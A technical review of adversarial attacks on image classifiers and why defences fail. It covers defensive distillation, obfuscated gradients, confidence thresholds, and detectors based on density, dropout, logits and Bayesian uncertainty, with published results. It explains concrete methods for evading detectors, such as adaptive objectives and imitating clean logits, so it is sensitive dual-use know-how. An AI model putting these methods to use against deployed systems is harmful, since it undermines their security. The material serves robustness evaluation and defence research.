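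Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Carlini and Wagner intended κ to make this happen more often, because they suspected that confident examples would transfer better. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second rose steadily with κ, to nearly 100% at κ = 20. If a network's gradient is useless, an attacker can therefore make adversarial examples on another network and use them against the original target.

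### Defensive distillation

The best-known network with a useless gradient came from a defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a network twice using the temperature T that divides the logits before the softmax:

1. Train a first network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
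2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, for example 60% for "7" and 40% for "1" on a badly written 7.
3. Train a second network of the same design, again at T = 100, to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

They hoped that the softer labels would stop the network from overfitting its training images and make its output smoother. A high temperature does reduce the gradient of the softmax output. They argued that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature was set back to 1, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

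Their attack altered a small number of pixels by a large amount. Defensive distillation cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while changing accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. The next year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the fast gradient sign method's success on digits also fell, from 88% to under 1.5%.

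Distillation reduced the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which should have raised suspicion. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues took the reduction as a sign of smoothness. But the network still told digits apart, so the probability of "3" had to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 somewhere between an image of a 3 and an image of a 7. If the output is that flat around the images, it has to be steeper somewhere between them.

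Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the cause to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature T of 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. The logits stay large when T is set back to 1. The sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

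If the logits in the frog example were multiplied by 100, frog would have 600 and cat 400. The probability of cat would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, so both it and its gradient would round to 0. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change which class has the highest logit for any image, so the same adversarial examples would still be misclassified.

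The larger logits would also make a confidence threshold almost useless. If the cat logit exceeds the frog logit by only 0.1 on an altered image, an ordinary network gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities, and a threshold would reject the image. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to above 99.9%.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the older attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and making two smaller changes. The distilled network then assigned the target class to 96.4% of the attacked digits, with about 36 pixels changed on average. Against an ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was, if anything, slightly easier to fool.

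Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the logit margin did not need the repair. They succeeded on every image in all three norms, on both digits and CIFAR-10. An attack counted as successful however much it changed the image, so the size of the change matters too. Distillation raised the average L∞ change from 0.16 to 0.18 on digits and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is larger than their verdict of "almost no value" might suggest, but 0.023 is still within the common budget of 8/255 (0.031). On digits, they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and the size of the change. They also made confident adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one, and at κ = 40 all of them worked.

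Using the logits isn't enough to make an attack work. One version of the older attack used them and also failed against distillation, because it gave every logit equal importance. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 counted as much as lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0, although only the second change affects the prediction. The margin objective avoids this by comparing the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

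### A hidden gradient is not robustness

Robustness depends on whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. When a gradient rounds to zero, those examples still exist, and the attacker only loses one way of finding them. They can instead get a usable gradient from the logits, restore the vanished one by rescaling, or use one from another network.

The mistake was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, whether by design or by accident. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect, and it kept 47% accuracy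 under attack.

### Removing the scale of the logits

The margin objective has a weakness of its own, because its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

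DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top of the fraction is the right class's margin. For the frog image, the ratio is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is again −0.5, and adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right, and becomes positive when it is wrong. Dividing by the gap between first and second place would not work, because the result would be −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attacker no slope to follow.

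Croce and Hein tested different losses on dozens of published networks, using the same attack each time, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The four CIFAR-10 networks below come from Pang and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack: cross-entropy | Under attack: logit margin | Under attack: DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
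| Pang | 93.5% | 85.6% | below 1% | below 1% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |

Pang's network looks the most robust of the four when judged by cross-entropy alone, but it has almost no robustness. The choice of loss hardly matters for Mądry's network, where cross-entropy does slightly better. DLR isn't always the strongest loss, but it fails less badly. Croce and Hein also ran six versions of ordinary PGD with each loss and compared each loss's best result on each network. By that measure, the plain margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

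AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, therefore combines four attacks. The first two run their own attack, once with cross-entropy and once with a version of DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Later work suggests that the size of the logits was more to blame than cross-entropy itself. Croce and Hein had already found that dividing the logits of Atzmon's network by a constant made the cross-entropy attack far more effective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, recalculate the best factor at every step from the current logits to minimise the rounding error. On a network with the same 81.3% clean accuracy, this reduced accuracy under a cross-entropy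 attack from 79.1% to 40.1%, close to AutoAttack's 39.8%. For most networks the attack improved by only a few points, and on one, the rescaled loss reduced accuracy only to 47.1%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8%.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses the scale of the logits as a defence, multiplying them by a random positive factor for each query to confuse attackers who can see only the scores. The top class stays the same, but its apparent lead changes from query to query. The factor cancels in a ratio like DLR, which an attacker can compute from the logarithms of the returned probabilities if the system doesn't round them too heavily. The defence therefore seems to depend on attackers not using such a ratio.

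DLR's scale invariance is a disadvantage for an attacker who has to beat a confidence threshold. The altered frog image from earlier, with logits of 5.1 for cat, 4.9 for frog and 2 for deer, has a confidence of 52% and a DLR of 0.065. If every logit were ten times larger, the DLR would still be 0.065, but the confidence would be 88%. A threshold of 80% would reject the first image and accept the second. DLR is a good loss for finding wrong answers, but beating a threshold requires an objective that also rewards a larger margin.

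## What happens when an attacker aims at the threshold?

The usual attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, so it lowers the right class's probability without regard to how the other classes share the rest. The adaptive attack of Stutz and colleagues instead maximises the highest probability of any wrong class:

max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Suppose there are three classes, the correct one is frog, and the threshold τ is 80%. The attacker has found two altered images within the budget.

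| Altered image | Frog | Cat | Deer | Cross-entropy loss | Largest wrong probability | Output at τ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.45 | ⊥ |
| B | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.84 | cat |

An attacker who chooses by cross-entropy keeps image A, which the system rejects, and discards image B, which it would have accepted. A defender who tested the system only with this attack would count the rejection as a success for the threshold.

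The two objectives also lead the search in different directions. At image A, the cross-entropy gradient is −0.90 for the frog logit and +0.45 for both cat and deer, so the attack pushes the two wrong classes up equally and has no reason to break the tie. If the attacker instead maximises log p_cat, the gradient is +0.55 for cat, −0.10 for frog and −0.45 for deer. Most of the downward push now falls on deer, because deer is what keeps cat below the threshold. (Taking the logarithm doesn't change which image is best.)

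### The maximum-confidence attack

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot generalised this idea in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks against Confidence Thresholding Models* (2018). Their maximum-confidence attack runs an existing method such as PGD once for every wrong class, raising that class's probability as far as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the result with the highest confidence. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image needs nine runs. Stutz and colleagues avoid most of that computation with a single run that raises whichever wrong class is currently most probable, though it may settle early on a class whose probability later stops rising. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) uses a similar objective called "High Confidence Misclassification".

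CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of a software library that includes the attack, gives the main guarantee. If the underlying search always finds the best altered image for each class, the attack achieves the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 50%. Only one class can pass a threshold τ above 50%, so the system fails on an image exactly when some wrong class can reach a probability of at least τ within the budget. With a perfect search, the attack finds the highest probability that any wrong class can reach, so if that is below τ, no other attack could succeed.

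The argument fails when τ is below 50%. With τ at 40%, the attack would rank an image with 46% frog, 44% cat and 10% deer above one with 30% frog, 41% cat and 29% deer, because the first has a higher cat probability. But the system correctly classifies the first image as a frog, and only the second fools it.

The guarantee also depends on the search finding the highest log p_t within the budget, which nobody can promise for a deep network because there may be many lower peaks where the search could get stuck. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot name linear models as the one realistic setting in which they can prove the attack optimal. When each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, log p_t is a concave function of the image, so it has no such lower peaks, and a careful gradient search finds the maximum.

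Keeping the threshold τ secret gives little protection. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that an attacker working on a single image doesn't need to know τ as long as it is at least one half, because the most confident mistake is the best choice whatever τ is. Knowing τ helps only when the attacker has many images and limited computing time, because they can stop working on each image once it passes the threshold and spend the time on the others.

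A single set of attacked images is therefore also enough to test every threshold above 50%. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot plot a curve with one point for each threshold, showing its success rate and failure rate. The success rate is the share of clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and the failure rate is the share of attacked images that it accepts and misclassifies. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. By this measure, they found that simple defences did well on MNIST digits but not on CIFAR photographs.

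The curve's reliability depends on how well the attack searches for confident mistakes. Goodfellow drew several curves for the same digit classifier, which had been regularised (trained with a penalty that gave it some resistance to attack), with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The classifier looked better under a maximum-confidence attack with 40 steps of PGD than under one with 1,000 smaller steps. It looked even worse when he repeated the attacks from several starting points and kept the most confident mistake for each image.

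### Thresholded robust error

A curve is awkward to compare across many defences, so Stutz and colleagues reduce it to one number at a fixed threshold. Their thresholded robust error is

RErr(τ) = Σₙ max 1[c(x′) ≥ τ and f(x′) ≠ yₙ] / Σₙ max 1[c(x′) ≥ τ]

Here c(x′) is the confidence, f(x′) is the leading class, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each sum runs over the test images xₙ, and each maximum is over all x′ within ε of xₙ, including xₙ itself. The numerator counts the images for which some allowed change produces an accepted mistake, and the denominator counts those for which some allowed change produces any accepted answer. When τ is zero, the system accepts everything and the formula gives the ordinary error rate under attack.

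This measure differs slightly from the robust accuracy with detection that Tramèr defined. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the system misclassified 50 clean images and rejected 10 others, and the attacker succeeded on 340 more. Suppose the attacker can also make the system accept a wrong answer on all 50 misclassified images, but can't get any version of the 10 rejected images accepted. The thresholded robust error is then 390/990, or 39.4%, against a failure rate of 40% by Tramèr's measure. The figures differ because Tramèr counts the 10 rejected images as failures, while Stutz and colleagues exclude them.

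The difference is tiny with so few rejections, but a system that rejected nearly everything could get a very low thresholded robust error from the few images left. The threshold therefore has to be fixed in advance. Stutz and colleagues set it so that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass, because they consider it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correct answers. They choose it using 1,000 clean images set aside from the rest.

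They then attacked 1,000 other test images with seven methods, most of which maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most confident mistake found for each image. Their main attack adds momentum to PGD and takes a step only if that raises the wrong class's confidence, otherwise reducing the step size. The table gives the results for networks with ordinary training, including on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

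| Test set | L∞ budget | Clean error, no threshold | Clean error, with threshold | Thresholded robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% |

The threshold removed some ordinary mistakes, as the work on untampered images would suggest, but did almost nothing against the attacker. The most it can have lowered the error under attack is 0.1 percentage points, on SVHN, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Stutz and colleagues also tried rejecting more clean images, with thresholds that passed 98% and 95% of correct answers, but report only slight improvements across the methods they compared.

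The error was also 100% on all three datasets under the L2 and L1 budgets tested. It was lower when the attacker could change only a few pixels: 92.3% on MNIST with 15 pixels, and 83.7% on SVHN and 84.7% on CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels. The threshold may partly explain this, but it is also harder to fool a network by changing so few pixels.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) explains why confidence thresholds fail under attack. Networks with ordinary training tend to have high confidence, such as 95%, on both clean and attacked images. The true class has that 95% when the prediction is correct, but less than 5% when it is wrong. A threshold on the true class's probability would therefore separate correct predictions from mistakes perfectly, and in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment it gave 100% accuracy on the accepted images. Nobody could use this rule in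 practice, because it requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Confidence-based rejection uses the largest probability instead, which an attacker can keep high while making the true class's probability low. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a detector for vision sensors, still cites as a major limitation of confidence-based detection that adaptive attacks can keep confidence high.

### What a confident mistake costs

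Defenders can still argue, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did, that a confident mistake requires a larger change to the image. A threshold could then push some attacks over the budget even if it can't stop them in principle. If the logit margin falls steadily as the image changes, an attacker who has changed the image enough to reach a tie must change it further to reach the required confidence. The attack then succeeds only if enough of the budget is left at the tie to cover that further change.

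Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Attack as Defense* by running Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images with increasing values of κ, the logit margin by which the wrong class has to lead. The second column below follows from κ and the number of classes.

| κ | Lowest possible confidence | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
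| 0 | 10% | 1.71 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.91 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 86% | 2.11 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 98% | 2.32 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 2.53 | 0.99 |

A confidence threshold does force the attacker to make larger changes, especially on CIFAR-10, where a mistake with at least 99.7% confidence needed 2.4 times as large a change as a mistake at any confidence. On MNIST the increase was 48%. The additional change needed per unit of margin is also nearly constant on MNIST, at about 0.1, so raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% would increase the required change by only about 0.24.

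These changes still fit within the usual budgets. Zhao and colleagues set L2 limits of 8.4 for MNIST and 1.6 for CIFAR-10, derived from L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.03. An average attack on CIFAR-10 reaches a tie at about a quarter of the limit and 99.7% confidence at about 60%. On an undefended MNIST network, the attack succeeded on every image even at κ = 20, where the confidence is above 99.99999%. The L2 limits somewhat favour the attacker, because they allow some pixels to change by more than the original L∞ budget. But Stutz and colleagues found much the same under L∞ budgets, so the looser limits don't explain the attacker's success.

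A threshold can help when the attacker's budget is large enough to cause a misclassification but too small to cause a confident one. For the average CIFAR-10 image in the table, a 99% threshold would help at L2 budgets between 0.41 and roughly 0.9. Below 0.41 the attack fails even without a threshold, and above roughly 0.9 it can reach 99% confidence. Individual images vary around these averages, so a threshold could stop some attacks outside that range and miss some inside it.

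The distortion an attacker needs may also rise suddenly at some point. In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) show adversarial versions of one image at several confidence levels, measured by how many standard deviations the largest logit lies above the average. They could raise this score from about 4 to 12 with changes invisible to the naked eye, but going beyond 12 required much more distortion. This is a single example, and the misclassification was already very confident at a score of 12.

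Adversarial training makes confident mistakes harder to produce, because even a bare mistake then takes up much of the allowed perturbation. Zhao and colleagues repeated their attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the same L2 limit of 1.6. It succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, on 21% at κ = 10 and on none at κ = 15 or above. So a confident mistake can require a larger perturbation than the limit allows, but a defender can't easily use this fact. To force the attacker to κ = 10, the threshold would have to be about 99.96%. In the adversarially trained networks that Seguin and colleagues examined, few clean images had margins above 5, and a margin of 5 gives a confidence of at most 99.3%. On such networks, a threshold of 99.96% would reject nearly every clean image along with the attacks. For a threshold to be useful, clean images must have larger margins than an attacker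 can reach, and Stutz and colleagues changed the training method to try to produce that gap.

### Adding a second detector

A defender could also make high-confidence attacks harder by adding a detector that checks something other than confidence. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) argue in *SafetyNet* that an attacker then has trouble evading both checks. Their detector examines which units are active in the network's late layers. They found that confident mistakes tended to produce more abnormal patterns, which made them easier to detect, while mistakes with normal-looking patterns tended to have low confidence. A confidence rule could therefore catch many of the mistakes that the detector missed.

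For CIFAR-10 their rule rejects an image if the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest, which is the same as requiring a logit margin of at least 1.4. They tested it on attacks designed to fool both the classifier and a detector. The detector was either their own or a small neural network that Metzen and colleagues had proposed attaching to the classifier.

| Images | Mean confidence | Rejected by the confidence rule | Misclassified and undetected, without the rule | Misclassified and undetected, with the rule |
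|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| L0 attack, SafetyNet detector | 74.0% | 43.6% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| L2 attack, SafetyNet detector | 69.4% | 54.0% | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| L0 attack, neural network detector | 95.7% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| L2 attack, neural network detector | 96.7% | 5.5% | 12.3% | 11.6% |

The confidence rule cut the attacker's success by half or more with the SafetyNet detector, but barely helped with the neural network detector. With the latter, the attacked images had about the same confidence as clean ones, and the rule rejected a smaller share of the attacked images than of the clean ones.

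Gradients probably explain much of the difference. The neural network detector has a smooth gradient that an attacker can follow while keeping confidence high. Lu and colleagues designed their detector to give almost no gradient, by rounding the activations to a few levels and comparing them with stored examples. The attacks on it may therefore have produced low confidence because the search worked poorly, not because there were no confident, undetected mistakes to find.

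An attacker can also work around a missing gradient. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attack that trains substitute networks to copy the target's logits on noisy versions of the images. The attacker then makes adversarial examples on the substitutes, checks them against the real classifier and any detector, and raises κ if none of them works. The attack fooled an adversarially trained network that used thermometer encoding, which blocks gradients by rounding pixel values, on all 100 CIFAR-10 images tried. The mean L2 change was 2.79, above the limit of 1.6 that Zhao and colleagues used. Thermometer encoding doesn't include a detector, so this is only indirect evidence about SafetyNet.

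Zhao and colleagues report a better result on MNIST from combining two detectors. Their own detector flags images that are unusually easy to attack again, which catches mistakes close to a decision boundary. The other is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, which catches large changes by flagging inputs that it reproduces badly. At κ = 0, 21% of the attacked images got past the autoencoder, and at κ = 20 about 3% got past their own detector, but none got past both at any κ they tried. However, the attacker adjusted only κ. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could add its reproduction error to the objective and look for a confidently misclassified image that it reproduces well.

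## Do other signals of uncertainty hold up better?

A system can identify uncertain inputs to reject using signals other than the largest softmax probability. It can add an output trained to recognise attacks, compare the input with the training data, check whether several networks agree, or examine the logits directly. Much of the early evidence on these alternatives comes from Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 tested ten detectors against attackers with and without knowledge of the defence.

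### A class for attacked inputs

Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, attacked every training image, gave the attacked images the new label, and trained a new network on the clean and attacked images together. A digit classifier then has eleven logits, and the system rejects any input whose eleventh logit is the highest.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for MNIST. It caught 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker had targeted the original network and didn't know about the extra class. They then attacked the defended network directly. Their usual objective requires the target class's logit to exceed every other logit, and the extra class only adds one more logit to the comparison. The attack succeeded on every image, and the mean L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Hiding the defended network from the attacker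 helped little, since an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence.

Gong and colleagues used a separate network as the detector. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single eleven-class function. It keeps the classifier's ten logits and adds

z₁₁ = (d + 1) · max zᵢ

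where d is the detector's own logit, which is positive when it flags an attack. With the highest class logit above zero, z₁₁ exceeds it exactly when the detector would reject the image. An attacker can treat the merged function as an ordinary network and look for an image on which a wrong class beats all ten others. This also succeeded every time, with a mean change of 2.31. They chose a formula that is mostly linear in the logits so that its gradient would keep a fairly steady size.

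On CIFAR-10, which neither group had claimed to defend, the detectors did badly even against attackers who did not know about them. They had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

### Distance from the training data

A confident mistake might still look unusual inside the network. Feinman and colleagues measured this in the last hidden layer, just before the logits. If h(x) stands for the values in that layer, the density score of an image x is

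D(x) = (1/n) Σₛ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

The sum covers the n training images s of the class the network predicted, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An image close to many training images of its predicted class gets a high score, and the system rejects images with low scores.

Rejecting low-density images failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals, so this rule would tend to reject the originals instead.

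On MNIST the detector did catch unaware attacks, and the attacker had to add a penalty to the objective:

max( −log D(x′) − m, 0 )

Here m is the median of −log D among the training images, so the penalty disappears once the attacked image is at least as typical as half of them. Carlini and Wagner found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the penalty was gone. The attack worked, but the mean L2 change rose to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. Carlini and Wagner think the detector did better on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar methods had already shown some resistance on digits.

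### Disagreement under random dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, normally only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards and ran each image through the network many times. They expected a clean image to get the same answer whichever units were off, and an attacked image to get varying answers. If p_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r, the uncertainty score is

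U(x) = average of ‖p_r(x)‖² − ‖average of p_r(x)‖²

which is the variance of each class probability across the runs, added up over the classes. Suppose that half the runs give frog 100% and the other half give cat 100%. The average of the squared lengths is 1, the squared length of the average (50%, 50%) is 0.5, and U is 0.5. If every run gives frog 90% and cat 10%, U is 0.

With 30 runs per image, this score caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner first tried to beat it as they had beaten the separate detector, by building U into an eleventh logit, but the defence still caught 60% of the attacked images. The attack failed because U is computed from softmax probabilities, so its gradient varied by several orders of magnitude and no single constant c worked. Objectives built on plain probabilities had the same problem.

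Their second attack left U out altogether. They sampled K copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of switched-off units, and minimised the sum of the usual logit objectives:

f₁(x′) + f₂(x′) + … + f_K(x′)

If all K copies assign the image to the target class, a new random copy will probably do so too, and U will be small even though the attacker never computes it. This attack succeeded on 98% of images.

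The table compares the changes Carlini and Wagner needed with and without each detector. The fourth row is for the small network that Metzen and colleagues attached to the classifier's inner layers.

| Detector | Test set | Mean L2 change without it | Mean L2 change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density in last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
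| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout disagreement | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout disagreement | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Dropout made the changes needed to attack CIFAR-10 about five times larger, by far the biggest relative increase in the table. But a change of 1.1 is still imperceptible and well inside the L2 limit of 1.6 that Zhao and colleagues used.

### Patterns in the logits

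Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a ceiling for each class on the size of the logits, which softmax hides. They took the highest logit of each correctly classified training image, calculated the upper quartile and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of these values, and rejected any image whose highest logit was more than k interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. With k = 3, the rule rejected only 0.07% of genuine CIFAR-10 images. It catches what they call over-optimised examples, in which the attack kept raising the target class's logit long after the confidence reached 100%.

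On MNIST, *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found the opposite pattern. The highest logit averaged 16.5 on clean digits, 10.8 after an iterative gradient attack, 8.8 after the fast gradient sign method and 3.4 after DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. Attacked logits can evidently fall above or below the normal range, depending on where the attack stops, and an attacker who knows that range can stop inside it.

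Ozbulak and colleagues argue that assuming an attacker who knows both the model and the defence is unfair to the defender. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the system. The disagreement matters little for a simple ceiling on confidence, since an attacker who stops at 99% confidence would probably stay below the ceiling even without knowing about it.

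A subtler test adds random noise and watches how the logits respond. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, observed that an ordinary adversarial example tends to be surrounded by images that the network would assign to the true class, so noise partly undoes the attack. For an image x that the network assigns to class y, they compute how much each other class i gains on y when they add noise η:

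gᵢ(x) = average over η of [ (zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)) − (zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)) ]

The altered frog image from earlier has logits of 5.1 for cat and 4.9 for frog. If adding noise changes these to 4 and 5 on average, the frog logit goes from 0.2 below the cat logit to 1 above it, a gain of 1.2. The test standardises each gain against the gains for clean images with the same pair of classes, and rejects the image if any gain is unusually large.

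On CIFAR-10 the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks while rejecting 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The test still detected 71.4% of these attacks, but rejected 4.5% of clean images.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why that attacker did so poorly by splitting the gain into two parts:

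gᵢ(x) = average of [ zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ]

An attack that stops at the decision boundary makes the first part large, because a little noise moves the image back across it. PGD makes the second part large, because it raises the wrong class's margin far above normal. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part but leaves the margin abnormal. To pass this test, the attacker needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise, so maximising confidence is a mistake.

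To get one, they copied the logits of a clean image. For each attack they picked an unaltered image x_t of another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

within the 8/255 budget. This fooled the classifier every time, and the test caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged this objective over noise, the test caught none.

Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack that imitates the average logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise. Both detectors they tested flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images, the statistical test caught at most 2.2% of attacked images, and a small neural network they trained to detect attacks from the same logits caught at most 1.6%.

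Hosseini and colleagues then retrained the detector on the imitations, and its detection rate rose to 62.7%. When they added the detector's own loss to the attack, the rate fell to 1.7%. Twenty-five rounds of attacking and retraining produced a detector that caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images made to evade it. They conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one kind of network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but the result is very clear within that setting.

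### Bayesian networks

An ordinary network has one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights, given the training data, and averages the predictions of networks sampled from it. This allows it to separate two kinds of uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

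If two networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network both give frog 50% and cat 50%, the image itself is ambiguous. If one gives frog 99% and the other gives cat 99%, the average is still 50% each, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and it reflects what the model hasn't learned. Several groups expected the sampled networks to disagree about attacked images, because these supposedly lie away from natural ones.

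*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of approximating the distribution over a network's weights. One is dropout, and two are forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true one. The fourth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is the most accurate but practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights.

They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain ones at rates rising in steps from 0% to 99%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across those rates. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first scores 12.5%. Their two-stage attack uses 40 steps of PGD to look for a wrong answer, then 40 more to lower the uncertainty.

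| Method | MNIST, single-step attack | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, two-stage attack | CIFAR-10, two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | – |
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Variational, over weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Variational, over functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 20.1% |

All four look good against the single-step attack. Against PGD, three of them do worse than random rejection, even though plain PGD isn't designed to lower the uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a partial exception, so Feng and colleagues somewhat overstate the failure when they say every method fails. Its 60.2% on MNIST means uncertainty still separated some attacked digits from clean ones. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it scored 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The attack averaged over only ten sampled networks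 at each step, and a stronger one might do more damage.

Earlier papers had reported much better results. One group claimed 97% accuracy under PGD for digit networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but Feng and colleagues measured 2.2% after correcting the attack code. The code applied softmax twice, once inside the network and again in the loss, so the gradient nearly vanished whenever the network was confident. Feng's group found the same error behind a claim that dropout uncertainty could detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. After they fixed this and other faults, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

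Novelty rejection also failed. Feng and colleagues took pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should reject, and altered them to lower the classifier's uncertainty. On the same scale, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47% and the other methods scored between 15% and 20%, so the networks mostly rejected genuine digits before the clothing.

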